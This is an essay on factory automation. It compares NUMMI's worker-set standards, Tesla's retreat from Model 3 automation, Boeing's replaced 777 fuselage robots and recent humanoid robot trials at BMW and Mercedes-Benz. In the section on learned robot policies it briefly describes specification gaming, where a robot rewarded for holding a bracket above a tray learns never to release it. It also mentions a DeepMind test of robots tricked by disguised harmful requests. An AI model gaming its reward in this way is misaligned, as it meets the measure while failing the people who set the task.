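*The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’* (Adler, 1992) is a study of NUMMI based on interviews with 16 managers, workers, engineers and union officials. About 85 percent of the workers NUMMI hired had worked at the old Fremont plant, one of GM's worst. When that plant closed, it had more than 700 unresolved grievances, and about a quarter of the workforce was absent on a typical day. Within two years of starting production, NUMMI was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States, and absenteeism was about 3 percent.

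The old plant had employed 82 industrial engineers. Joel Smith, a union official, described how job design usually worked in the car industry. An engineer in an office calculated how long each movement should take and gave the design to the foreman. The foreman nodded and redesigned it to his own liking. The worker also nodded, did the job another way, and pretended to follow instructions when the boss walked past.

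If Smith is right, nobody did the job the way the written standard described it. A robot programmed from that standard would have followed the engineer's guess and left out whatever the foreman and the worker had added to make it work.

At NUMMI, small teams of workers, not industrial engineers, set the methods. Team members used stopwatches to time one another working without running or rushing, and picked the best performance. They broke it into small pieces, tried to improve each one, compared the result with the other shift's best method and wrote down the version both shifts would use. Everyone then had to follow it to the second. When somebody found a better way, the team could change the standard through a set procedure.

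Ted Holman, a team leader in the body shop, thought engineers missed things such as the height of the parts rack or the position of a hose because they had never done the job. He admitted that the teams also had some silly ideas, and only realized they were silly when they tried them. Bill Borton, who managed the stamping department, said its best line had gone from 240 pieces an hour to nearly 400 in two years. He attributed more than 90 percent of that increase to training and workers' suggestions.

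A worker who saw a quality problem was supposed to pull a cord. The team leader then came over, and if they could deal with the problem before the next car was due to enter the team's area, a second pull kept the line moving. Otherwise, the line stopped. Workers on final assembly pulled the cord about 100 times a day, and the line stood still for about 30 minutes of each eight-hour shift. In return, the plant learned of faults while their causes were still easy to see.

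Managers treated a gradual fall in the number of cord pulls as a sign of better quality, but the number also falls if workers stop reporting problems. Bob Silva, a team leader from the union's critical faction, said workers were pressured not to pull the cord and that supervisors sometimes restarted the line without asking what was wrong. Adler's later interviews suggested that this was temporary.

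Standards written by workers had gaps too. Lamar Huntzinger, who worked in assembly, complained that his standards often left out fetching parts from a storage bin or replacing a broken tool, so he had to hurry to make up the time. Carlos Romero would not tell anyone when he had seconds to spare, because he expected managers to fill them with more work. He had some reason to worry, since NUMMI's standards kept an experienced worker busy for about 57 seconds of every minute, compared with about 45 at the old plant. Even so, nobody Adler interviewed wanted to go back to the old plant.

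### How much of the difference automation can explain

Adler reproduces a 1986 comparison of four plants by John Krafcik, a former quality engineer at NUMMI. Framingham was a GM plant in Massachusetts, and Takaoka was the Toyota plant in Japan that served as the model for NUMMI. The corrected hours allow for differences in welding automation, the number of welds, the size of the car, its optional equipment and workers' breaks.

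| Plant | Labour hours per car | Corrected hours per car | Reliability score (Consumer Reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM Framingham | 40.7 | 30.8 | 2.1–3.0 |
| GM Fremont, 1978 | 43.1 | 29.1 | 2.6–3.0 |
| NUMMI | 20.8 | 19.6 | 3.6–3.8 |
| Toyota Takaoka | 18.0 | 18.0 | 3.8–4.0 |

Framingham needed 19.9 more hours per car than NUMMI. Correcting for welding automation and four other factors reduced the gap to 11.2 hours, so the five factors together explain at most 44 percent of the original gap. Automation alone explains less, unless some of the other corrections widened the gap. If GM had given Framingham the same welding equipment as NUMMI, most of the gap would probably have remained. Toyota's success in Japan supports this conclusion, since it was less automated than Nissan, according to the Tuck case study.

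The corrections don't account for how easily the parts of a car fit together, and NUMMI built a Toyota design that was already in production in Japan. The design probably helped a good deal. Adler argues that it can't be the whole explanation because NUMMI came so close to Takaoka, but both plants built much the same car, so comparing them can't show how much the design helped. When Krafcik later had eight car companies rank their competitors' products by how easy they were to make, Toyota came first and GM tenth, and the rankings correlated strongly with the productivity of the companies' assembly plants.

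NUMMI's defects also rose when it introduced a new product. In 1989 its customers reported 117 problems per 100 cars in the first 90 days, compared with an industry average of 151. When it brought in the Geo Prizm, along with several new suppliers, the figure rose to 145, slightly worse than the average at the time. A year later it was back at 117. Standard work evidently didn't prevent the kind of jump in defects that Levitt and his co-authors measured when the plant they studied added new variants.

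### Tesla's missed targets

Tesla planned to make the Model 3 with far more automation than its earlier cars. It originally aimed to build 5,000 a week by December 2017, according to DW's *Tesla posts record quarterly loss* (2017). Business Insider reports that it built 260 in the third quarter of that year, after aiming for 1,500 in September alone. In November Tesla moved the 5,000-a-week target to the end of March 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that in January it moved the target again, to the end of June, and expected to reach 2,500 a week by the end of March. It missed that figure too, producing 2,270 cars in its best week up to mid-April.

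The worst delays were at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, where a four-zone line packed cells into modules, four of which went into each car. Tesla (2017) told shareholders in its third-quarter letter that outside suppliers had done key parts of the first two zones, and that its own engineers had to take over and redesign them. It also assured them that the car itself was "not difficult to build".

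By May 2018, Tesla (2018) had conceded that it made a mistake by "adding too much automation too quickly". It had gone back to manual or semi-automated work on portions of the module line, in part of the system that moved materials, and in two steps of general assembly, the stage at which a factory fits components to the painted body. The semi-automated module lines worked so well that Tesla expected to make enough modules for 5,000 cars a week before a new automated line arrived from Germany.

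General assembly then became the main worry. Tesla had designed its line, GA3, around hundreds of robotic lifters that brought components to the cars, and the lifters broke down too often. Small losses multiply, as they do along a line of linked stations. If the line needs all of, say, 200 lifters and each is available 99.9 percent of the time, the line can run only about 82 percent of the time. If each is available 99.5 percent of the time, the line can run only about 37 percent of the time.

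Tesla kept working on the lifters but also built a second line, GA4, with a layout and processes like those for its older, less automated models. GA4 helped the company reach 5,000 cars a week at the end of June, six months after its original target date. In its next letter, Tesla (2018) described quality and production cost on GA4 as roughly equal to those on GA3.

The comparison between these two lines is the most useful one in the episode because they built the same car for the same company at the same time. Tesla gives no figures for either line, and GA3 was still having problems, so a mature GA3 might have done better. Even then, it could not have saved much, because general assembly, excluding components, made up only about 3 percent of the cost of a Model 3.

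Tesla kept most of its automation. It claimed in its May letter that the Model 3 was the best-made car it had ever produced "based on every measurable metric", largely because of automation. Three months later it described the car's quality as only "on par" with that of its older models. The equal quality of cars from GA3 and GA4 is another reason to doubt that robots improved general assembly. They may well have improved welding, where a robot can put hundreds of welds in the same places on every body. Tesla's claim about safety is easier to believe, because robots took over awkward jobs such as fitting seats and wheels.

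### The robot that placed fibre mats

On the investor call that accompanied the May letter, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave an example of automation that had gone too far. According to Tesla's transcript, *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), the company had built a robot with a vision system to place and glue fibreglass mats, which Musk called "basically fluff", on top of battery packs. The robot often failed to pick up a mat or placed it in the wrong spot, and the line kept stopping.

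Soft material is difficult for a robot to handle because it has no fixed shape. To pick up a metal block, a robot needs six numbers to describe the block's position and orientation. Once gripped, the whole block moves with the gripper. A mat sags and folds, so the camera's measurements may no longer be accurate after the robot lifts it. Air leaks through the fibres and weakens a suction gripper, and an end stop that would straighten a block may crumple a mat. A person can feel whether she has picked up one mat or two, and she smooths down the corners without thinking.

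Better cameras and grippers might have solved these problems. Musk instead asked whether the car needed the mat. Tesla compared the cabin noise in a car with the mat and one without, found no difference, and dropped the part.

The robot's task specification evidently included placing a mat on every pack, but not what the mat was for. A perfect robot would have met that specification thousands of times a week without making the car any better. So would a person placing mats by hand, and since that would have worked, people might have gone on doing it for years. The robot's failures at least made somebody ask. (The test Musk described covered only noise, so it would not have revealed any other purpose the mat served.)

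Musk also said that the engineers who kept such a machine running cost far more than placing the mats by hand. If a worker needs 20 seconds per mat, 5,000 packs a week would take about 28 hours of work. Having one engineer on duty around the clock, roughly as Musk described, would take 168 hours a week at higher pay. He added that gross margin, the figure investors usually ask about, might not fully include the engineers' cost. Lutz had made much the same complaint about American carmakers' accounts.

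### What Tesla automated afterwards

Tesla called its retreat temporary and expected full automation to "take back over" eventually. Musk was less consistent on the call, where he described the reduction of automation in general assembly as temporary but also said some jobs suit people and others suit machines. He expected costs to fall when Tesla removed stations badly suited to robots, which would be a reason to leave those jobs with people.

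The automated module line arrived late. Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla, reported in February 2018 that the line was already working in Germany and that Musk expected it in Nevada in March. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Airlifts Robots To Save Money* (2018) describes six planeloads of this equipment arriving in late May. Later that year Tesla planned to add more machines from the same German subsidiary, and its head of investor relations hoped they would make module production three times faster and three times cheaper.

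In its letters for the next two quarters, Tesla didn't mention full automation returning to the two steps of general assembly. Labour hours per Model 3 fell by more than 30 percent between the second and third quarters, according to Tesla (2018). Tesla didn't attribute the drop to robots, and a factory can cut its labour hours that fast just by running more smoothly, as the plant that Levitt and his co-authors studied cut its defects. *TSLA Update Letter 2019 3Q* (2019) reports that by late 2019 Tesla had built a factory in Shanghai for about 65 percent less per unit of capacity than its American Model 3 system. Some of that saving may have come from simpler equipment and lower building costs in China.

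### Does stabilizing first explain the results?

On the May call, Tesla's finance chief, Deepak Ahuja, said he expected most of the extra workers to leave the line "once we stabilize production", after which Tesla would automate "where it makes sense". The Tuck case study also draws the lesson from GM that production should be stable before it is automated. It quotes Charles McElyea, an automation engineer, who said that a company without a prepared workforce can only "automate confusion".

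The rule makes sense because people can keep a new process running while they learn about it. A worker who gets a bent bracket can straighten it, fit it and tell somebody. After a hundred such exceptions, an engineer knows what a robot would have to cope with. If the robot is there from the start, each exception may stop the line, and while the cars back up, the engineer has to work out whether the part, the fixture or the program was at fault.

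But Tesla's own factories don't always fit the rule. By May 2018 its body shop, which was almost entirely automated, could already weld more than 3,000 cars a week. Carmakers had been welding with robots for decades, so other companies had already stabilized the process. The fourth zone of the module line is harder to explain, because it was fully automated and the product was new. Yet after what Musk called "enormous improvement", it was making enough modules for 3,000 cars a week. So engineers can sometimes stabilize a process after the robots are in place. For other jobs, such as the five-axis milling of the 1950s, nobody could have run the process by hand first.

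Haste is a rival explanation that fits Tesla well, since the company wanted to reach 5,000 cars a week within months of starting production. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Hitch in Nevada gigafactory slows Tesla Model 3 production* includes a warning that equipment faults become much more expensive to fix at a late stage. Haste fits GM less well, since GM had years to notice that its spending wasn't working and its board kept approving more. The two explanations, haste and the rule, also partly overlap, because a company in a hurry is likely to skip the weeks in which it would have found the exceptions. Having plenty of time helps little if the company never looks for them.

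The rule leaves out product design, among other things. On the May call, Musk said there was "no question" that Tesla could have made the Model 3 much easier to produce. Six months earlier, the company had told shareholders that the car was not difficult to build. Besides the mat, Musk mentioned a hole in every battery pack for a front motor. On cars without a front motor, Tesla covered the hole with a plate, which added a manufacturing step and another part that could fail. If Tesla had followed the rule literally, it would have stabilized and then automated the placing of both the mat and the plate. It would have done better to ask first whether each step was necessary, as Musk eventually did with the mat and as the Cadillac engineers did with their bumper bolts.

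However, the car's design can't explain the difference between GA3 and GA4, because both lines built the same car. The number of lifters and their breakdowns explain it better. Companies still have reason to consider robots when they design a car. Tesla designed the Model 3 to need fewer than 50 steps in general assembly, about 70 percent fewer than usual, partly so that robots could do more of the work. If a company waits until people have perfected the job by hand, it may end up with a car that no robot can assemble. It can avoid this by designing the car for robots without buying them yet.

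Distrust between managers and workers may be the main reason GM struggled so much to stabilize anything. Jeffrey Liker, a professor who advised GM, told the radio programme *This American Life* in 2010 that a vice-president had ordered a GM manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make his own plant look the same. The manager knew this was hopeless, because the photographs could not show why people at NUMMI worked as they did. A photograph of the cord, for example, would not show whether a worker who pulled it could expect help or a reprimand.

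Adler considers other reasons why the Fremont workers changed. Many had been unemployed for two years and were afraid of losing their jobs again, and NUMMI gave applicants three days of tests. George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee, agreed that the closure had made people more receptive, but said closures elsewhere had not had the same effect because managers had gone on as before. The tests also turned away relatively few people, and NUMMI rehired the union's whole leadership.

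Distrust is harder to assess at Tesla, because nearly everything known about its retreat from automation comes from its executives. Musk said that production had improved because the company asked all its employees for ideas, "no matter how junior", but no worker's account is available to confirm this. If he was right, Tesla learned from its workers about many of the same problems that Toyota's system was designed to find. Boeing also gave work back to people when it replaced the robots that assembled its 777 fuselages.

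GM workers who knew how to make a badly designed job run had good reason to keep quiet, because Roger Smith was publicly threatening to replace workers like them with robots. NUMMI had a policy of avoiding layoffs. Mark Hogan, one of its managers, thought this policy was fundamental to getting suggestions, because workers could propose a faster method without putting anyone out of a job.

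## Boeing's replacement of its 777 fuselage robots

In 2013, Boeing began planning to have robots fasten together the fuselage of its 777, a large twin-engine airliner. The work seemed to meet the rule that a process should be stable before a company automates it. Mechanics had been building the 777 since the early 1990s, and by Boeing's account every finished aircraft met the same standards. Boeing introduced the robots in 2015 and started replacing them in 2019. In between, its managers learned how much the old process had depended on corrections nobody had written down.

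A 777 fuselage has a forward, a middle and an aft section, each made of curved metal panels. Mechanics on both sides of the skin drilled holes where the panels met and fastened the panels together. Boeing's *777 Quality Information* says the robots were to drill holes for and install about 50,000 fasteners. Boeing (2014) gave the figure as 60,000 when it announced the system. Mobility Engineering's *Boeing Reveals Innovative Method of Building 777 Fuselages* cites Boeing as saying that more than half of all injuries on the 777 programme had happened in this phase of production, which was a good reason to automate it.

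### Two robots at one hole

A rivet starts as a metal pin with a head at one end. One mechanic puts it through the hole and hammers it from outside, while another holds a heavy block, called a bucking bar, against the inner end so that the metal spreads and locks the panels together. Boeing's new system, Fuselage Automated Upright Build (FAUB), gave both jobs to robots made by KUKA, which mostly built robots for car plants. AIN's *Robotic Automation Is Key to 777X Production Transition* (2015) describes the robots drilling the holes and riveting, with the inner robot serving as the bucking bar.

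Both robots had to reach the same hole from opposite sides of the fuselage skin. In Boeing's US patent application *Mobile Platforms for Performing Operations Inside a Fuselage Assembly*, a platform first brings the tool roughly into place, and the tool then aligns itself with an exact spot on the panel. The panels must also be held tightly together, because a drill can push them apart and leave metal chips in the gap.

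Then the robots had to press at the same time and with matching force, or the panel would bend. *Two-stage riveting* (Oberoi, Arriaga and colleagues, 2018), a patent granted to Boeing, describes squeezing the rivet in two stages until it fits tightly in its hole, while keeping the forces from the two sides balanced.

Small error rates add up here, as they do on a line of linked stations. If each of the two robots did its part correctly 99.5 percent of the time, independently of the other, someone would have to find and redo about 100 of every 10,000 rivets.

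With FAUB, Boeing also stopped using large floor-mounted fixtures to assemble the panels and switched to determinant assembly, in which parts have features that align them with each other. Suppliers drilled extra holes in the panels, and mechanics lined up these holes while the panels sat in a movable cradle. The robots' program could then rely on every panel being in the position shown in the drawing.

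### What the mechanics had been correcting

That assumption often failed at first. The Daily Herald's *Boeing’s automated 777 production system is back on track* (2017) reports that Jason Clark, the Boeing vice president in charge of 777 operations, and his colleagues discovered that the old process had not always put panels and rivets in exactly the same place. Mechanics had adjusted for the small differences as they worked, but a robot would drill at the programmed point even if the panel was crooked. Getting the panels into position sometimes put production two days behind schedule before any drilling had begun.

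This knowledge was not especially tacit, since Boeing could have measured how far panels differed from the drawing. But it had little reason to while mechanics were adjusting for the differences. The 777 process produced stable results, but the people running it did not know everything that kept them stable.

Dominic Gates of The Seattle Times visited the new building in 2016 and reported in *Boeing’s struggle with 777 assembly robots adds to Everett production snarl* that two pairs of robots were working only on the heaviest joints, which needed larger rivets through thicker metal. The robots were meant to do the hardest 20 percent of the fastening in each section, and mechanics did the rest by hand. On one freighter, engineers tried the robots on a sharply curved area for the first time. After several hundred rivets, they saw that the work was not precise enough, and mechanics had to remove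 the rivets. On another aircraft, somebody changed the software slightly and ran it without simulating it first, and the robots scored a skin panel so badly that Boeing had to replace it.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing ditched the robots on its 777 line*, Boeing also struggled to keep each pair of inner and outer robots moving together, which held up production.

Boeing kept its line moving when jobs were unfinished, whereas NUMMI stopped the line when a team couldn't fix a problem in time. "No matter what, the production system moves," Clark told Gates. Mechanics further along completed the unfinished jobs, sometimes after the jet had left the factory. One veteran employee said each section came out of the new building with hundreds of incomplete jobs. Temporary fasteners stuck out of the skin and made the aircraft "look like porcupines". Mechanics in final assembly were working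 weekends, with two days off a month.

The policy protected delivery dates, but it left the robots' exceptions to people who had no say in the program. It also made the extra work hard to trace to the robots. Clark blamed much of the backlog on suppliers, one of which had just had a strike of nearly six weeks, and said some of the unfinished work came from manual jobs in the new building. The robots helped build one section on every other aircraft, or about one section in six, so they can't have caused all of the backlog. But the mechanics who called the system a "horrible failure" were describing the sections they received, and Boeing's later decision suggests they were right about the robots.

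By January 2017 drilling was now starting on time, and Boeing said accidents in the new building had led to about a tenth as many repairs as accidents on the traditional line. The Daily Herald doesn't say whether that figure is adjusted for the much smaller number of sections built there. Robots were still working on only every other forward section, although Boeing says it had fully implemented the new system by the end of 2015. GeekWire, a technology news site, described a mechanic who now watched the work through a camera on the robot's arm and made adjustments. He was glad to avoid the strain of drilling by hand.

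### Dividing the job again

In mid-2019 Boeing began replacing the robots on the forward and aft sections with flex tracks. A flex track is a pair of flexible rails held to the aircraft's skin by suction. A drill on a carriage moves along the rails and makes holes at programmed points. Mechanics then insert the fasteners by hand.

*Flex Track Drill*, a paper from 2003, explains that the machine takes its position from reference holes near the work and "does not rely on 'global' accuracy". A robot on the factory floor may have to allow for errors in the position of its vehicle, the cradle, the panel and its own arm. If these four errors are independent and each is typically 0.3 millimetres, the combined error is typically 0.6 millimetres (0.3 × √4). A drill mounted on the skin might have only two such errors, in the reference hole and in its own movement, which combine to about 0.4 millimetres.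 The robots could also reduce their error with fine positioning against the panel, but they needed to do this on both sides of the skin.

Oberoi, Draper and Thompson (2008) had already developed a system of several flex-track drills for the joints that run around the 777's fuselage. A year later, their *Production Implementation of a Multi Spindle Flexible Drilling System* (2009) described programs that compensate for variations in the fuselage's curve. The engineers introduced the system step by step, making it stable before trying to optimize it. Oberoi and Draper were also among the inventors of the two-stage riveting patent, so Boeing had engineers who knew the simpler machine when it chose the paired robots.

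Boeing also changed the fasteners. Designers had already replaced rivets with threaded pins called Hi-Loks in places where robots had struggled to drive the rivets. A Hi-Lok goes in from one side and a mechanic can then fit a collar on the other, whereas a rivet needs force from both sides at once. The collar's outer end snaps off at a set tightness, so the mechanic can easily tell when the fastener is tight enough.

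| Work on the 777 fuselage | Drilling | Fastening |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Mechanics | Mechanics on both sides |
| Forward and aft sections with FAUB robots | Paired robots on the heaviest joints | Paired robots on those joints, mechanics elsewhere |
| Middle section with robots | Robot outside | Robot inserts pins, mechanics fit collars inside |
| Forward and aft sections from 2019 | Drills on flex tracks | Mechanics |

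The new division of work followed what the robots had done well and badly. In 2016 Clark said the machine "drills a perfect hole every single time", but that closing the fasteners precisely took longer to learn. Once the drill is in the right place, drilling is much the same from hole to hole. It is also one of the most tiring parts of the job, so giving it to a machine still spared the mechanics some strain. Fastening varies more, because the parts may not meet perfectly and some places inside the fuselage are cramped. A mechanic can see or feel that a pin isn't seating properly and stop before forcing it.

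Boeing says the flex tracks delivered higher quality and needed less work by hand than the robots had, even though mechanics now insert fasteners that robots used to insert. The robots had probably created so much rework that fastening by hand took less time overall. Boeing gives no hours or defect counts to confirm this, and it planned no change in total staffing for the 777. It had also changed the fasteners before it decided on flex tracks, which may explain some of the improvement. The robots might also have done better with easier fasteners throughout.

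Boeing could have found this division of work sooner. On the middle section, where it was setting up equipment in 2016, it used a robot only on the outside and only fasteners with separate collars. Mechanics followed the robot's work from inside and fitted the collars. Two robots therefore didn't have to work together, and Boeing kept this arrangement when it removed the paired robots elsewhere.

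### What Boeing kept

The change was more complicated than typical headlines, such as CPECN's *Boeing gives up on robots and brings back humans for assembly*, suggested. People had been doing most of the fuselage work all along, and robots remained on the middle section and in 777X wing production. The flex tracks are themselves automated machines, closer to the numerically controlled drills of the 1950s than to a jointed arm. Boeing also kept determinant assembly and the movable cradles.

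After four years, Boeing judged the paired robots, the most ambitious part of the system, less reliable than a drill on rails. The company's description of the replacement as "changing the type of automation" understates this.

Boeing divided the job into steps and reassigned only some of them, whereas Tesla built a second, simpler assembly line when its automated one fell short. Boeing's approach kept the benefits of the machines that worked, but it also kept the new method of aligning the panels. Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer at Boeing, argues in *Written Testimony of Sam Salehpour* (2024) that the company had little choice because it had dismantled its old system before proving that the new one worked.

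### The dispute over force

Salehpour told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that Boeing had never properly redesigned the 777's parts for determinant assembly. As a result, he said, parts on hundreds of aircraft did not line up, and workers used "unlimited and unmeasured force" to align them. He said they used cranes and other heavy equipment and, in one instance, people jumped on pieces of an aircraft. According to the Chronicle's *New Boeing whistleblower alleges serious structural flaws on 787 and 777 jets*, he explained that the jumping bent the parts enough to align the holes briefly, so that a mechanic could knock a pin through.

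Engineers call the force that closes such mismatches fit-up force. A bent panel pushes against its fasteners as it springs back, so the joint is under stress before the aircraft has flown. Cabin pressure adds to that stress on every flight. Over thousands of flights, the extra stress from fit-up could make cracks appear sooner.

Boeing calls the 777 claims inaccurate and disputes the account of workers jumping on panels (Koenig, 2024, *Boeing fights off fresh whistleblower allegations*). Its main evidence is a test in which engineers assembled an aft fuselage more than a dozen times by the new method, then put a fuselage through 120,000 simulated flights, three times its design life. They found no problems related to the method. Boeing also says it updated its drawings and tolerances, that both assembly methods can require some fit-up force, and that production has needed only "small, local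 adjustments".

Boeing and Salehpour disagree about what an acceptance test should cover. A test that checks only whether the holes line up and the fasteners fit would pass a panel that workers forced into place as well as one that slid in. Salehpour wants Boeing to control the force too. Boeing relies on the fatigue test to show that the method is durable, but that test applies to production aircraft only if workers assemble them with similar force. Boeing's statement gives no force measurements from production. Salehpour's testimony gives figures for Boeing's 787 but none for the 777.

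A record of the force used on each aircraft would help settle the matter. It would also show whether a mechanic had moved a hole slightly to fit a panel, which may be a good correction, or bent the panel to fit the hole, which may hide a defect. These adjustments look alike in the finished product.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) investigated Salehpour's complaint, which mostly concerned the 787. AirlineGeeks' *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787* reports that his lawyer urged the agency to publish its report in June 2025. An FAA investigator had told her six months earlier that the report was finished, and she understood from his comments that it supported many of Salehpour's concerns. She did not say whether these concerns included the force used on the 777.

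## Robots that learn from demonstrations and instructions, 2024 to 2026

Boeing's robots drilled at the programmed point even when a panel was crooked. A robot with a learned policy can use a camera to find the panel's actual position and aim for that. Since 2024, developers have tried these robots in car, electronics and clothing factories. Many are humanoids, roughly human in shape, with two arms and usually legs. The developers hope manufacturers will be able to describe a new job to a robot, or show it some examples, instead of paying an integrator to program every step.

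### From camera images and a sentence to movement

Many of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, which converts images and language into motor control (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). When someone tells a robot to put the brackets in the tray, the model typically divides the camera images into small patches and represents both the patches and the words as lists of numbers. A neural network combines the lists and calculates the next short movement, perhaps one second of positions for every joint. The robot begins to move, the cameras take new images, and the model calculates again. If a bracket slips in the robot's grip, the new images may show it, and the next movement can adjust for it.

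Developers usually start with a model that has learned from text and pictures on the internet what objects such as brackets look like. They then train it on demonstrations, in which an operator steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the images, the instruction and the operator's movements. Training adjusts the model until its predicted movements are close to the operator's. A simple measure of the error is the average of (a − p)², where a is the operator's movement and p is the prediction.

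This measure can mislead when operators do the job differently. If half of them pass to the left of a post and half to the right, the predicted path with the smallest average error leads into the post. Newer methods can pick one route instead of blending the two, but developers still have to decide whose way of working to record.

Robots can also improve by trial and error, often in simulation, where failures don't damage anything. The software rewards successful attempts, and training makes the movements that led to them more likely. Somebody has to define success first, and a careless definition can lead to specification gaming. If the reward depends on a camera detecting a bracket above the tray, the robot may learn to hold the bracket there without ever releasing it.

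Demonstrations replace much of what an integrator would otherwise write. For a robot that moves blocks from a conveyor to a milling machine, the integrator states the goal in a sentence and no longer stores positions. Nobody has to write down the permitted size of a block, but the policy still works only for blocks similar enough to those in its training data. Engineers can find out how similar the blocks must be only by testing the policy.

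General Electric's record-playback tapes kept a machinist's adjustments but not the reasons for them. A learned policy can pick up the reason for an adjustment if that reason is visible to the cameras. If operators always turn the gripper to match a tilted block, the policy learns to turn it too. Rare problems are harder to learn because they seldom come up during a demonstration. If one block in 1,000 is cracked, a set of 200 demonstrations has only an 18 percent chance of including a cracked one (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). An engineer could add cracked blocks on purpose, but she would have to think of them first, as she would when writing a program.

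### What people still have to write or build

Another model can help check whether a step has worked. Google DeepMind pairs its action model with a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER, which plans the steps and tracks progress. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3 percent accuracy in identifying important moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee.

An imperfect checker causes extra work. Suppose a robot succeeds in 960 of 1,000 attempts, and the checker judges 95 percent of both the successes and the failures correctly. It catches 38 of the 40 failed attempts but also rejects 48 successful ones, so more than half of its alarms are false. Someone at the plant also has to define success for the checker. For example, whether a bracket may lie upside down in the tray depends on what the next worker does with it.

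Safety limits still have to be set separately from the task. Google DeepMind's models can detect a person entering the robot's work area and stop the robot, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A plant therefore needs protection that does not depend on the model, such as light curtains.

Robots that take instructions in ordinary language also bring a new risk, because someone might trick them into doing something dangerous. DeepMind has published a test of this with hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for the older Gemini Robotics ER 2.

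To fill trays in the order in which cars come down the line, the robot also needs that order from the plant's computers. An out-of-date record could cause the same mix-ups as at GM's Cadillac plant, even if the robot filled every tray perfectly.

### Figure's robots at BMW

In 2024 the California company Figure tried its humanoid robot, Figure 02, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. CollisionWeek's *BMW Successfully Tests Humanoid Robots at South Carolina Manufacturing Plant* (2024) describes a trial of several weeks in which the robot put sheet-metal parts into fixtures. A later pilot with the same kind of job used two robots and lasted 11 months (Assembly Magazine, 2025).

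In each cycle, the robot took three parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres. Ordinary industrial robots then welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three measures of success:

- Cycle time: 84 seconds in total, including 37 seconds for loading.
- Accuracy: all three parts loaded correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles per shift.
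- Interventions: no occasions in a shift when a person has to pause or reset the robot.

The accuracy target is stricter than it looks because one misplaced part spoils the whole cycle. If errors are independent, the robot must place each part correctly about 99.7 percent of the time. Even a robot that meets the target could spoil four of the roughly 430 cycles that fit in a ten-hour shift. Someone might then have to straighten the parts, which would count as an intervention only if that person also paused or reset the robot.

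Figure published these as targets and did not report its actual accuracy or number of interventions. There were presumably some interventions, because Figure says it learned from "every intervention logged".

Figure reports that the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours. At three parts a cycle, that is roughly 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds. At the required pace, the same work would have taken about 700 hours. The robots may have spent the other 550 hours waiting for the line, stopped, or running slow early cycles, but Figure does not break down the time. It also doesn't say how much of the robots' control was learned, so the trial is better evidence about humanoids than about learned policies.

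Walking was useful at BMW because the racks could stand a short distance from the fixture. For a fixed arm, BMW would have had to bring the parts within reach. Figure estimates that the robots took 1.2 million steps, or about 40 per car. But a walking robot also has more parts that can fail. The forearm failed most often, because it has to fit motors, wiring and electronics into a small space without overheating. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next robot.

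### One failure in 25 at Mercedes-Benz

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and the results of a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. In the trial, Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the Texas company Apptronik, took metal parts out of randomly filled bins and put them into trays in the order the cars on the line needed them (Abel, 2026, *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*). The reasoning model followed the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96 percent.

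This is an advance on the robots that needed guide rails and an end stop to find a part. DeepMind also prepared the robot in an unusual way, using Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulated trials and digital copies of workplaces. The robot therefore did much of its practice before it reached the factory.

A robot with a 96 percent success rate fails once in 25 attempts. At one attempt a minute, that is 2.4 failures an hour, or about 19 in an eight-hour shift. If every failure needed a person, one Apollo would need almost as many interventions as the eight robots that one worker looked after in Pfeiffer's German body shop.

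The number of errors left to correct depends on what DeepMind counted as one success. If a tray holds ten brackets, a 96 percent success rate per bracket means only about 66 percent of trays are entirely correct (0.96¹⁰). A 96 percent rate per tray means the robot gets about 99.6 percent of brackets right, or makes one mistake in roughly 245.

A robot that detects every failed pick and retries it with the same chance of success fails twice in a row only once in 625 picks, or about once in ten hours. But the 96 percent success rate may already include second tries. A robot is also more likely to detect that it has dropped a bracket than that it has put the wrong one in the tray, and the wrong bracket may go undetected until a worker tries to fit it to a car.

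DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts. The robot's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 percent to almost 100 if it succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, but only about 95 to 97 percent if it succeeded in 960 of 1,000. *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026), an article in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, reports that Google also didn't disclose the robots' speed or how often people had to help them, and gave no comparison with human workers. Abel thinks people do this job with almost no errors.

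O'Shei (2026) argues in a short blog post, *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, that manufacturers care less about how many skills a robot has than about whether it can run thousands of cycles in a row without an error or a reset. A 96 percent success rate is far too low by that standard. A robot with that rate would have about a one in 700 million chance (0.96⁵⁰⁰) of passing an acceptance test of 500 good loads in a row, like the one for the milling machine. Even a robot with a 99.86 percent success rate would pass only about half the time.

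O'Shei also says that a dropped bracket stops the station and holds up the whole line. But if the robot fills trays well before the cars arrive, workers can keep the line moving with those parts while somebody picks up the bracket. Sorting parts into trays is therefore a fairly forgiving first job for an unreliable robot.

### An error-free shift in China

One Chinese trial came closer to the reliability O’Shei has in mind. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes the robot G2 at a large electronics manufacturer. Its maker, PIABOT Robotics, says the robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds. A robot with a 96 percent success rate would have failed about 91 of those tasks.

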